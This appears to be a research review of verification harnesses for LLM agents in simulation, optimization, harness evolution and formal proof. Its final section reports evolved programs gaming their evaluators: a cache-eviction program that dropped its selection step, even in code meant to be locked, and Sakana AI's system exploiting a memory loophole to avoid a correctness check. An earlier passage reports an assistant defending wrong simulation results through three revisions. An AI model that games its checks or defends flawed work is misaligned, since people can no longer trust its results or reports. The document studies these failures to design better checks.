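The same gap appears in fluid dynamics. In *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026), an agent called FlamePilot produced runnable files for all 16 test cases, but only seven met the benchmark's success criteria. Another agent, ChatCFD, scored 82.1% on execution and 68.1% on physical fidelity, according to *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026). *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents fix errors that the solver reports more easily than errors such as a mesh that doesn't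 represent an obstacle properly. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore score separately whether a simulation finishes, whether it is numerically sound, and whether it gives an acceptable value for the quantity the user asked about.

### Reading the equations back from the code

Song and colleagues check the equations directly. They work with MOOSE, an open-source simulation framework whose input files list objects with fixed mathematical meanings. One object adds the conduction term to the equation, another adds the time term, and others set the boundary conditions. A program can therefore translate the list back into equations without running the simulation. The harness works as follows:

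1. The language model turns the user's request into a "physics contract" that lists the terms, boundary conditions, starting values, coefficients and time scheme.
2. The model writes a MOOSE file, using the contract as a checklist.
3. A program reconstructs the contract that the file actually encodes.
4. The program compares the two contracts and computes a score, which is 1 minus the weighted share of items that don't match. A missing time term has a weight of 4, a wrong type of boundary condition 2, and a missing source 0.7.
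5. If the score is below 0.85, the model receives a list of the mismatches and revises the file, at most twice. The harness keeps a revision only if it raises the score.

In one case, a substance v was supposed to produce a substance u. The model's first file left out the link between them and fixed the value of u at one end instead of preventing flow through that end. The file ran and scored 0.62. After one round of feedback, the revised file scored 0.98.

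Song and colleagues tested the method on 220 problems with reference files written by experts. The table compares the method with a loop in which the model only tries to get the file to run. "Matches" means a score of at least 0.85 against the expert's file. All figures are percentages of the 220 problems.

| Model | Feedback | Runs | Runs and matches | Runs but doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
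| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution | 83.2 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4 | 60.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution | 82.3 | 42.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8 | 56.8 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution | 74.1 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7 | 60.0 | 27.7 |

Only about half of the files that ran matched the request with feedback from execution, compared with about two thirds with feedback about the equations. Files counted as running if the solver started work before the first error.

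Repairing a file until it runs can make the physics worse, because the easiest way to remove an error is often to delete the block that causes it. In one elasticity problem, the file referred to a material property it never defined. The model deleted the stress terms that used the property, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero.

The table makes the comparison step look more valuable than it is, because the equation-based loop also makes the model write a contract first. Song and colleagues separated the two effects in another experiment. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 when it wrote files directly, 0.800 with a contract, and 0.816 with the contract and feedback, so most of its gain came from writing down the physics before the code. DeepSeek averaged 0.599, 0.668 and 0.782 under the same conditions, and most of its gain came from feedback.

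Weaknesses in the harness help explain why so many files that run are still wrong. It compares each file with the model's own reading of the request, not with the expert's contract, which is available only for scoring. If the model misreads the request, the feedback reinforces the mistake. The passing threshold is also lenient. Under the published weights, the wall without its heat source would lose at most about 9% of the score, so it would pass and the model would get no feedback about the missing source.

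Coefficients are the third weakness. Of the imperfect files that models wrote directly, 12.5% were wrong only in their coefficients or material properties, and these still scored 0.94 on average. The contract and feedback lowered all three models' partial scores for coefficients, from 0.74 to 0.49 for Sonnet 4.6, though some of the drop may come from values that the program couldn't read as numbers. Song and colleagues built a separate check for coefficients, which flagged 32 of 176 files. The model fixed nearly all the mismatches in the 22 files they tried to repair.

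A strong model can also find wrong physics by reading the code. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) took 32 working solvers for textbook equations and made a faulty version of each, for example by flipping a sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of them correctly before running anything, and running the code added only 1.9 percentage points. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, gained 9.3 points from running the code. Even with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named none of the defects in 31% of the faulty solvers it correctly rejected. Its verdicts would be useful in a harness, but a proposer that relied on its explanations would often look at the wrong line.

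### Cases with known answers

Another way to check the physics is to simplify the problem until the answer is obvious. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher new to the field used GPT and Claude to simulate graphene growing from methane in a furnace. One version used an equation for gas of constant density, although the density changed about fourfold between the cold inlet and the hot zone. The simulation converged and showed the methane falling to about 27% of its inlet level, as if the growing graphene had used it up. Switching off the reaction exposes the error, because the methane level should then barely change.

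The researcher needed such tests because the assistant's explanations did not help. When the surface chemistry was wrong, the assistant defended the results with plausible physical arguments through three revisions. In another case, an inlet velocity about four times too high went uncorrected through 13 further prompts. Chiang and He recommend building the simulation in stages and setting a numerical criterion for each stage before starting it. The staged approach produced a simulation that converged and asking for the whole simulation at once never did, but this is a single case study.

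### Building a simulation one step at a time

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) automates a similar approach for Abaqus, a commercial program that computes stresses, vibrations and heat flow in solid parts. One agent asks the engineer about anything missing from the request. A second splits the work into steps, such as defining the material or applying the loads, and the engineer approves the plan.

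Each step has a contract with an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. For the concrete wall, the objective of one step could be to cool the right face with air. The approach would give the type of boundary condition, the cooling rate and the air temperature, and the verification would read all three back from the model, along with the face they apply to. This would catch the fixed-temperature error as soon as the agent made it. A third agent carries out each step in a loop:

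1. It writes a script for the step and runs it on a temporary copy of the simulation model built so far.
2. If Abaqus reports an error, the agent revises the script.
3. If the script runs, the agent checks the physics. It reads back properties such as the number and type of mesh elements, and looks at rendered pictures to check, for example, the direction of a load.
4. If both checks pass, the harness saves the changes, and the next step builds on them. Otherwise the agent writes down a diagnosis and tries again.

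Sometimes a check fails because of a mistake in an earlier step that the harness has already saved. The agent then undoes the faulty part, rebuilds it and restores the later steps that depended on it. Since this can disturb parts that were correct, the agent compares every affected item with the settings that last passed a check.

The harness also clears the agent's context whenever the agent starts to write, check or revise a step, and gives it only the current contract and a summary of the model. One run took 1,144 language-model calls, and the agent's context never exceeded 55,000 tokens.

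Lei and colleagues ran six standard problems three times each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 16 of the 18 runs, the result was within 10% of the published value. The agents made 134 rounds of repairs, and 117 of these fixed a problem within the current step. Eight faults got past the checks on their own step:

| Where the fault lay | Faults | Repaired later |
|---|---|---|
| The plan for the step | 2 | 2 |
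| The way the agent carried out the step | 4 | 4 |
| A conflict between steps | 2 | 1 |

Stricter local checks could have caught the four faults in the middle row, since the same checks caught them in other runs. They could not have caught the conflicts between steps, because each step was correct on its own, as were the parts of the careless 6 × 6 split of 36.

One of these conflicts caused the first failed run. Two steps used different units, and the mismatch appeared only when the agent extracted the result. By then nearly the whole model depended on the mismatched units, and the attempted repair ruined it. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress of the right size with the wrong sign. No check caught the error, though a contract that stated the expected sign might have.

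The results don't show how much the checks helped, because Lei and colleagues didn't test the system without them. The agents also had help from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer and requested corrections in 27 of 134 reviews. It didn't have the published values. All its corrections concerned what the simulation should represent, such as the direction of a load, and a solver can't detect errors of this kind.

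### Leaving the numbers to an optimizer

The missing heat source is an error in the simulation's structure, while the wrong conductivity is a wrong number in a correct structure. Language models can propose many useful structures but are inefficient at finding good numbers by trial and error. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) therefore handles structure and numbers separately. The language model writes a program with gaps for the numbers, and gives a range and a first guess for each gap. A conventional optimizer then fills the gaps, and the harness scores the structure with the tuned numbers in place.

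Let f(s, g) be the score of structure s with the model's guesses g, and let F(s) be its score with the best possible numbers. The tuning gap is

Δ(s) = F(s) − f(s, g).

An ordinary harness measures only f(s, g), which equals F(s) − Δ(s). Suppose structure A scores 0.3 with the guesses and would score 0.9 after tuning. Structure B scores 0.6 with the guesses and would score 0.7 after tuning. The harness keeps B and discards A. In general, it selects the worse structure whenever the better structure's gap is larger by more than the difference in tuned scores. In this example, the gaps differ by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the tuned scores by 0.2.

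If the model's guesses are the best possible, every gap is zero. Both harnesses then get the same scores and select the same structure, and the optimizer has nothing to improve. If the gaps are equal but not zero, both still select the same structure, but tuning improves its final score.

In one of Gallego's tests, none of which involved engineering simulations, a team of simulated agents had to divide its time between picking apples and cleaning a river. In the hardest version, one of Gemini 3.5 Flash's policies had the lowest score of all its proposals with the guessed numbers (−0.10) and the highest after tuning (0.58). The table gives results with Gemini 3.5 Flash for this game and two other tasks. The middle column shows results when the optimizer worked on a fixed structure.

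| Task | Model alone | Optimizer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| River cleaning, hardest version (score) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Sending data between cloud providers (cost) | $213 | $317 | $169 |
| Sending data within one provider (cost) | $109 | $157 | $102 |

The gain was small within one provider, where the cheapest paths are already nearly optimal. Claude Opus 4.8 gained under 1% on the same task.

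Gallego also predicts that the advantage grows in proportion to the average gap, but the evidence is mixed. One mathematical test function had the largest average gap measured, 419, yet the two methods tied because both essentially solved the problem. Each method had only three proposals per task, so the differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

Tuning adds little time when an evaluation takes seconds and a model call takes minutes. Gallego used about 100 evaluations per structure. If each evaluation is an engineering simulation that runs for hours, the harness needs an optimizer that uses far fewer.

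### Why a fitted model needs unseen data

An optimizer can also hide a structural error by adjusting parameters until the model fits the data. Suppose a model omits the wall's heat source, and a sensor on the right face reads 70 °C. The optimizer can match that reading exactly by raising the conductivity from 2 to 3.33. The error shows up at a second sensor in the middle, which the optimizer didn't use. That sensor reads 90 °C, but the model predicts 85 °C.

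If the optimizer can use both sensors and set a separate conductivity for each half of the wall, it matches both readings with values of 5 and 2.5, still without a heat source. A new experiment that cools the left face to 20 °C exposes the mistake, because the middle of the real wall settles at 30 °C due to the source, while the model predicts 20 °C everywhere.

Gallego notes that a stronger optimizer overfits more strongly, and recommends a final check on data that never enters the feedback. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes a harness that enforces this separation. An agent receives measurements from a physical system and proposes equations for it by any method. The harness keeps the test data out of reach of the agent's tools. The agent delivers several candidate models and recommends one, and the harness records the recommendation before computing any test results.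 The user can then ask for another round, but the harness labels it "test-informed", because the user may have seen the test results and passed on hints.

Derner and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol 30 times on data from a mobile robot, a disc with dry friction and a laboratory fermenter. Every run produced a valid model and cost at most $3.38. For comparison, they ran PySR, a program that searches for formulas, in its default configuration and in one that had more functions and selected formulas by simulation error. On the robot data, the second configuration reduced the training error from 0.065 to 0.026 meters, but its average test error was 0.056 meters, compared with 0.050 for the default. The difference in test error could be chance, but the much better fit to the training data clearly did not improve the test results. The models that GPT-6.1 Sol recommended had test errors of about 0.04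 meters.

Recording the recommendation first also keeps the agent from being credited with a better model than the one it recommended. On the friction data, when the agent had a description of the system, its recommended models had an average test error of 0.042 radians. The best model in each set of candidates averaged 0.028. Reporting the second figure would make the agent's error look a third lower, even though nobody could have identified those models without the test data. The test data was sealed from the agent but not from the researchers, who used it while they developed the harness.

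Testing on unseen data can still fail to reveal wrong physics if the data rarely covers the situation that matters. When the agent had no description of the friction system, its models predicted the test data about as well as when it had one. But all five recommended models implied that the disc would start to move by itself from its resting position with the motor off. The test recordings contained little of the disc at rest, so this flaw hardly affected the error. When the agent had the description, the harness also tested every candidate against three physical requirements, including one that rules out this behavior, and found no violations among 22 candidates. More than half of these tests only checked a large sample of points, so they did not prove that the requirement always holds.

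## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness

A harness can raise accuracy because it is well designed or because it gives the model more attempts. Many of the earlier results, such as those from o1-preview in the planning loop and from Imbue's search, could have either explanation.

A fair comparison gives the harness and repeated sampling the same model and the same budget. In repeated sampling, the model tries the same problem again until the budget runs out. The unit of the budget matters because two harnesses can make the same number of attempts at very different cost, as Rodionov's did on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison should also report coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, separately from the accuracy of the final answers, since extra attempts raise coverage even when nothing picks out the right answer.

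### Identical copies as a control

In *More Programs or More Rolls?*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses that language models had written. Six models wrote 35 Python programs that all called the same solver, GLM-5.3-Flash. Some programs took a vote among several samples, and others had the solver check its own draft. The baseline program called the solver once.

On 386 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the baseline got 95.1% right and every generated program did worse. But for 99.2% of the problems, at least one of the 36 programs was right. This could mean that different programs are good at different problems, or just that 36 attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer.

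To find out which, the researchers ran the baseline and eight of the generated programs three times each, and did the same with nine identical copies of the baseline. They then computed the headroom, which is the gain from picking the best program for each problem in hindsight over always using the single best program. It was 2.33 percentage points for the different programs and 2.16 for the identical copies.

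Identical copies of a program can appear to have headroom because picking the best copy for each problem after seeing the results takes advantage of luck. Suppose nine copies each solve every problem with probability 0.9, and each is run three times. A given copy gets a problem right in all three runs 73% of the time, so at least one of the nine almost always gets all three right, and picking with hindsight scores close to 100%. The best single copy scores about 91%. The apparent headroom is nearly nine points, although choosing among identical programs can't help on new runs.

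The generated programs differed consistently from one another, but mostly in what they got wrong. On 100 problems, at least one of them did worse than the baseline in all three runs. They consistently beat the baseline on only one problem, and only because of a formatting difference. The correct answer was 12, and the scoring program rejected "12th grade" from the baseline but accepted the same words, formatted differently, from the generated programs.

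Xu and colleagues also trained a selector to choose a program from the text of the question. After training on 100 other problems, it chose the baseline every time, so it gained nothing. With equal numbers of runs, the different programs had almost no advantage in coverage either:

| Runs per problem | Coverage, different programs | Coverage, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.45% | 98.24% |
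| 9 | 98.70% | 98.63% |
| 15 | 98.70% | 98.69% |
| 27 | 98.70% | 98.70% |

The first row compares the baseline with itself, so its gap of about 0.2 points is due to chance. The gaps in the other rows are all smaller. The generated programs probably also used more computation, since one run could include several calls or samples. A single run of the baseline was right 95.9% of the time on average. The remaining three points of coverage, about 11 problems, are useful only to someone who can recognize the right answers.

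This experiment doesn't show that specialized harnesses are useless. The baseline left few problems unsolved, and the analysis excluded 14 harder problems with incomplete data. Three runs per program were also too few for the researchers' main test of specialization. In a simulation with two strong specialists, where perfect selection would have gained 17.5 points, the test detected them every time with ten runs per program but never with three.

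### Different code with the same behavior

The same researchers found more room for improvement on BIRD, a benchmark where the solver writes a database query to answer a question. They ran the baseline three times on 400 questions at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, but it still got 58 of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others. The best run scored 65.75%, while coverage over the three runs was 72.25%, a gap of 6.5 points from rerunning identical code.

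Groups of about five to seven different programs had gaps of 8.3 to 9.4 points on the same questions. The extra attempts could account for most of that, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments handled stored responses differently. Assigning each program a strategy and screening out programs that didn't implement it made no clear difference. On a larger set of questions, the gap was 0.16 points smaller with these measures than without them.

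Execution records from a smaller BIRD experiment help explain why different programs can behave alike. Of 12 generated programs, six described a retrieval or self-checking step in their documentation but made only one call to the solver. One hand-supplied program contained a repair loop that started when the database reported an error. On all ten traced questions, the first query ran without an error, so the loop never started. Another program made repairs but sometimes submitted an explanation in English instead of a query, which turned right answers into wrong ones.

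One of the traced questions asked what percentage of a set of playing cards was available in simplified Chinese. The baseline's query counted entries in the wrong rows and returned 8.7728, while the correct query returns 8.7734. A repair loop can fix only the mistakes that its check detects, and this query ran without a database error, just as the engineering simulations ran with the wrong equations.

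### Searching for a better harness

Harness evolution uses a language model to improve a harness automatically. The model proposes changes, a program tests the new version on a set of tasks, and the results guide the next proposal. This is also a propose-then-verify loop, with the harness as the candidate. Because the search uses many attempts and test results, a fair comparison gives repeated sampling the same budget and feedback.

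Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, harness evolution did no better than simple ways of using extra attempts, whether or not the methods could see test cases. The evolved harnesses also carried over poorly to new tasks. Evolving a harness for a single task worked better in games, where it beat a search baseline with the same budget by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set. Perhaps this is because information from a game's early levels remains useful in later ones.

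Other equal-budget results are similar. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports success rates of 65.7% for an evolved harness and 64.2% for the original on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The two harnesses got different results on only four tasks. Evolution can also make a harness worse. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two established methods produced harnesses that scored below the starting one in half of 24 tests, by as much as ten points. The method that ran the most trials did not score best.

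*Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (Seyoum and Mittur, 2026) examined whether evolution can combine several improvements in one harness. In each of 12 debugging tasks from NVIDIA, an agent had to find the function that caused a hardware test to fail. The agent always used Kimi K3, and Claude Opus 5 proposed changes to the harness.

The first successful harness restricted the agent to searching for text it had already seen, limited how much it read, and forced it to give an answer before time ran out. A later version kept these rules and added others, such as a requirement to distinguish the cause of a fault from the check that detected it. Each harness had five attempts per task:

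| Harness | Solved on first attempt | Solved at least once | Right attempts | Finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Evolved | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 20 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Later, larger version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The larger version doubled the original's coverage but produced only about a quarter more correct attempts. It averaged 2.1 correct attempts out of five on the tasks it solved, while the original averaged 3.4 on the tasks it solved. The main improvement was that the agent finished more of its attempts. About a third of the evolved harnesses' finished attempts were correct, compared with half of the original's, although some of the additional finished attempts were probably on harder tasks.

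Together, the two evolved harnesses solved 11 of the 12 tasks, but neither was better on every task. The larger version solved one task that the earlier one never did, and sometimes solved another that the earlier one had failed all five times. It also failed a task that the earlier version had solved. Its prompt was 47% longer, so the added rules may have interfered with the old ones, but Seyoum and Mittur couldn't rule out chance. The combined total also comes from ten attempts per task, five with each harness, so ten attempts with the larger version alone might have solved 11 tasks too.

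The same problem is more serious in a larger search, which tested 958 versions of a harness once on each task. The best version solved four tasks, and the versions together solved ten. Even a task that the model solves once in 200 tries on average would almost certainly be solved at least once in 958 attempts. Without identical copies of one harness as a control, we can't tell how many of the ten solutions depended on differences between the harnesses.

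Improvements on a few tasks can disappear in a larger test. In a separate search with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an evolved harness raised the average score on four validation tasks from 0.375 to 0.725. In a rerun on all 12 tasks, it solved two, the same number as the original. On a different benchmark, where the agent could compile and simulate its hardware designs while it worked, an evolved harness passed 61 of 142 tasks, compared with 45 for the original. That feedback may explain why evolution did better there, even though the agent never saw the results of the final tests on a task.

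### When more structure lowers success

A more detailed harness can do worse than a simple one with the same model. For instance, greater recursion depth lowered some of Qwen3-Coder's scores. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen: too many steps (over-decomposition), rules that exclude useful actions (over-pruning), and instructions that encourage an agent to claim more than it knows (hallucinated execution).

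They illustrate the first with an addition game. An agent has to reach a total of 100 in equal stages. In one version, each step adds a random amount from 6 to 14, and the agent has up to four steps to land within 2 of each stage's goal. With a single stage, it can't succeed, because four steps add at most 56. With 20 stages, each goal is 5, so the agent has to draw a 6 or 7 on its first step. This happens about one time in six, and it would have to happen 20 times in a row. The best number of stages lies in between, and allowing more steps per stage doesn't help when the goals are smaller than the agent's natural step.

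Real agents can usually carry out a small task, so the harm from splitting too finely must partly have other causes. In the researchers' test on Terminal-Bench 2, one model wrote a plan of one to ten steps from the task description alone, and GLM-5 carried it out. Longer plans therefore contained more guesses about files the planner hadn't seen. The success rate peaked at six steps, but the test had only 32 tasks with one attempt per plan, so the best number of steps could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

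Guidance about how to carry out a step can help or hurt. Suppose that 80% of the time, an agent chooses an approach that can still succeed (odds of 4 to 1). Instructions that triple those odds raise the chance to 92% (12 to 1), while instructions that halve them lower it to 67% (2 to 1). Making the instructions stronger increases whichever effect they already have.

To test this, the researchers had a model describe charts from the underlying data, without seeing the images. As they added up to ten general instructions about what an analysis should contain, the share of descriptions with unsupported claims rose from about 20% to nearly 90%. With instructions to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 35% as more were added. Another model judged the descriptions. Each percentage is based on at most 18 of them, but the rise to nearly 90% is too large to be noise.

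Wang, Li and colleagues propose a partial harness, which prescribes only the first few stages and leaves the rest to the agent. In this made-up example, each prescribed stage succeeds 95% of the time:

| Prescribed stages | Chance that the agent finishes the rest | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 82% | 70% |

Adding another prescribed stage is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's chance of finishing the rest by a factor of at least 1/0.95, or about 5%. The third stage raises that chance by only 2.5%, from 80% to 82%. A more capable agent needs less help, so the best harness for it usually has fewer stages.

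There is little evidence from real tasks. On one scheduling task, an agent with a ten-step plan kept revising the middle steps and never finished, while an agent with only the first three steps completed the task. The task's official success rate is 80%, so one success with the short plan is not surprising.

### Proof checkers as verifiers

For some programs, a harness can replace test runs with a proof. Lean is a programming language in which a developer can write a program C, a condition P on its inputs, a requirement Q on its results, and a proof of the statement

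for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

Lean's proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules. Simulating sample runs tests only the inputs that someone tries, so a program that fails on one number out of billions will probably pass, even though it can't be validly proved correct. But a proof covers only the written requirement. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a problem in a similar language, Dafny, where the written requirement was only that the result be at least zero. A program that ignored the task and always returned 0 passed. A few test runs with known answers would have exposed it. The checker is sound in the same limited sense as VAL, which can't detect a rule missing from its domain file.

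A proof checker can also check a decomposition before anyone solves the parts. To split a theorem, a model proposes several smaller statements (lemmas) and a proof that together they imply the theorem. If that proof passes, the theorem is true as long as every lemma is, so the checker would reject an error like splitting 36 into 6 × 6. A split with a false lemma can still pass, since a false statement implies anything, but that lemma would then be impossible to prove.

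*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses sample runs to avoid wasting effort on such lemmas. Its harness tries random inputs on each lemma, which takes little compute, and discards the whole split if it finds a counterexample. The proof checker then has to confirm only the lemmas that survive. A counterexample turned up in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. In the remaining runs, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits because the lemmas weren't shown to imply the theorem.

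Their system proved 62.0% of 427 program-verification tasks. The best of the other systems proved 23.8% with 128 attempts per task. The other systems' success rates leveled off quickly as attempts increased, so repeated sampling alone seems unlikely to close the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the harness, because the researchers also trained their own model. In another test, on the Verina benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash proved 26.4% of the tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro first split the theorems. Part of that gain may come from the second model.

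### Recursive splitting compared with local repair

The Lean part of Tan's thesis uses GPT-5.3 Codex in every comparison. The main test has 26 tasks that an earlier baseline had failed. In the simplest harness, the model writes a complete answer and then has up to five chances to repair it using Lean's error messages. The other harnesses split proofs into lemmas, either once or recursively. In the last one, a "proof reviser" also reads the errors and decides whether to repair a proof, split it further or give up on it.

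| Arrangement | Solved (of 26) | Model calls | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer with repair | 12 | 159 | $18.85 |
| One level of splitting, no strong repair loop | 7 | 4,204 | $57.59 |
| One level of splitting with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $97.58 |
| Recursive splitting | 11 | 5,962 | $101.65 |
| Recursive splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 | $154.15 |
| Recursive splitting with repair and search tools | 17 | 3,194 | $43.51 |
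| Recursive splitting with proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 | $132.69 |

Adding local repair to one level of splitting doubled the number of solved tasks. Switching to recursive splitting without enough repair lowered the number solved from 14 to 11. Giving the simplest arrangement access to Lean's search and inspection tools, without more guidance on when to use them, cut its score from 12 to 6.

The best arrangement solved six more tasks than the simplest one, but it used 20 times as many calls and cost about seven times as much, though the cost records are incomplete. A fair comparison would rerun the simplest arrangement until it had cost the same amount. If a task has a 10% chance of success per run, seven runs (about equal cost) would solve it about 52% of the time, and 20 runs (equal calls) about 88% of the time. Rerunning the simplest arrangement might therefore have solved some of the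 six extra tasks without any splitting.

Tan reports no numbers for this comparison. The thesis discusses parallel work by Leo Yao, who ran many agents side by side with a few well-chosen tools. Tan concludes that parallel attempts find good candidates but use more compute as their number grows, that local repair fixes small errors with less compute, and that recursive splitting is best reserved for hard tasks that need intermediate results. Trying the methods in that order is sensible, but Tan's conclusion is a qualitative judgment.

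The results on other tasks are weaker. A recursive arrangement solved 7 of 42 Verina tasks that simpler methods had failed to solve, for about $299. The researchers chose these tasks because earlier runs had failed, so another run of a simple method would probably have solved some of them too. On 30 proofs from a real cryptography library, recursive splitting solved two. Writing whole answers and repairing them solved three, or five when the model also had tools. These proofs depend on the library's existing lemmas and conventions, and the recursive harness used much of its budget on splits that didn't lead to a proof.

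### A small cost comparison

A small experiment published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website suggests that a harness can make a cheap model a good substitute for an expensive one. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain had coding agents build the same web service ten times with each model, both with and without a harness. The harness supplied specifications, examples and test feedback. A run succeeded only if the finished service passed 178 separate tests.

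GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the harness, but the harness raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three runs without the harness and all ten with it, at $0.27 per run with the harness. Luna with the harness was as reliable on this task as Sol without it, and cost a third less.

Luna's improvement is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single programming task. The agents in the harness also had specifications and examples that the others lacked, so the gain may not come only from the feedback. At a success rate of 30%, Luna would need 3.3 runs on average to produce a working service, so repeated sampling without the harness would be cheaper if each run cost less than about $0.08. The developer would need a reliable test to identify the run that worked.

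## Programs that gamed their evaluator

The engineering simulations with the wrong equations contained honest mistakes that running the solver happened not to expose. Gaps in a check matter more when a harness searches for the highest score, because it keeps any candidate that scores well, including those that do so only because of a gap.

### Why a longer search can give a worse answer

Suppose a harness keeps the best-scoring of many candidates. Honest candidates score at most 90, while one candidate in 1,000 scores 95 through a gap in the check without solving the problem. The chance that such a candidate wins grows with the length of the search:

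| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner exploits the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Extra tries don't change the share of right answers if a harness picks at random among accepted candidates, but they lower it if the harness picks the highest-scoring one. A program that exploits the gap between the evaluator's score and the intended task outscores every program that doesn't. Evolutionary search makes this worse by building new programs from the exploit.

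This can happen without intent. The model that proposes the candidates may have no information about the gap in the evaluator. A coding mistake can produce the exploit, and the ranking then selects it.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) measured the effect in a small experiment without a language model. A search program drew answers to arithmetic questions from a pool of templates, kept those that a checker rewarded, altered them and repeated the process. The checker was faulty because it read the first number in a response instead of the final answer. By the last round it rewarded 97% of the responses, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of them. When the search used the stricter checker instead, that checker accepted 76%.

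The faulty math checker rewarded a wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. The pool contained ready-made exploits, so these numbers don't measure how fast a model would find one.

### A cache policy that kept everything

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem by accident in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for every token in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. For a long prompt, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the numbers for some of the tokens.

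The researchers used evolutionary search to write such policies. Each candidate was a short Python program with one function that scored the tokens by importance and another that returned the positions of the k tokens to keep. A Qwen model proposed edits to the programs. The harness scored each program by how well Llama-3.1-8B did on RULER with the reduced cache. RULER is a set of long-text tasks, such as finding a phrase in a long document.

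In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6. Llama scored 95.7 with the full cache, so these programs appeared to discard 88% of the tokens at almost no loss. The researchers found this suspicious and looked at which tokens the programs kept. Both kept all of them. The original code and the edited code differ by five characters:

```
np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # the positions of the k highest scores
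np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # all positions, in a different order
```

Suppose four tokens have scores of 5, 1, 9 and 3, and k is 2. The function `argpartition` orders positions 0 to 3 so that the two with the highest scores come last, for example 1, 3, 0, 2. The ending `[-k:]` then selects the last two, 0 and 2. Without that ending, the program returns all four positions, and the cache does not shrink.

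The rest of the harness treated whatever the program returned as the tokens to keep. No part of it checked how many there were. The researchers restored the missing characters and tested the programs again:

| Policy, discarding 88% of the tokens | RULER score |
|---|---|
| No compression, for comparison | 95.7 |
| Both evolved programs, selection step missing | 95.6 |
| Best policy from the project's other runs | 84.6 |
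| ChunkKV, an existing method | 69.2 |
| First evolved program, repaired | 68.2 |
| Second evolved program, repaired | 27.0 |

The first repaired program scored within the range of the existing methods (42.2 to 70.6), and the second scored below all of them. Without the selection step, the importance scores no longer affected the result, so the search could not distinguish good scoring rules from bad ones.

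The missing condition was that a program must return exactly k different positions, all within the text. The harness now checks this at every stage and treats a violation as invalid output, not as a low score. The condition is looser for policies that keep whole chunks of text, because the number of tokens then depends on the chunk size. These policies must return at least one position, still with no repeats and none outside the text. A policy that kept every chunk would still pass, so the harness also needs a limit on how much a policy can keep, or a chunk selector that candidates can't edit.

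### Locked code that wasn't locked

In a longer run of 1,500 steps, Poudel and colleagues put the selection function outside the code markers that showed which part of the file the model could edit. At step 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 without gaming the evaluator, close to the project's best result of 91.2 at the same compression. At step 1,264, a new program replaced it with a score of 95.6. An edit had again removed the selection step, this time from code that the researchers had meant to lock.

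The markers didn't limit what the model could change, because OpenEvolve, the search software, didn't mention them in its standard prompt and accepted edits anywhere in the file. The harness also didn't check the number of positions. The search lost its best legitimate program, though the researchers recovered it from a saved record.

They propose three fixes. OpenEvolve should reject edits outside the markers, which takes about ten lines of code. The prompt should explain the markers, and the evaluator should detect programs that return everything. Changing the prompt alone would not be enough, because a model can ignore or misread an instruction.

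### An earlier public case

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users tested the programs and found that some of the gains weren't real. In its correction, Sakana AI wrote that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said it had closed many such loopholes and was revising its results.

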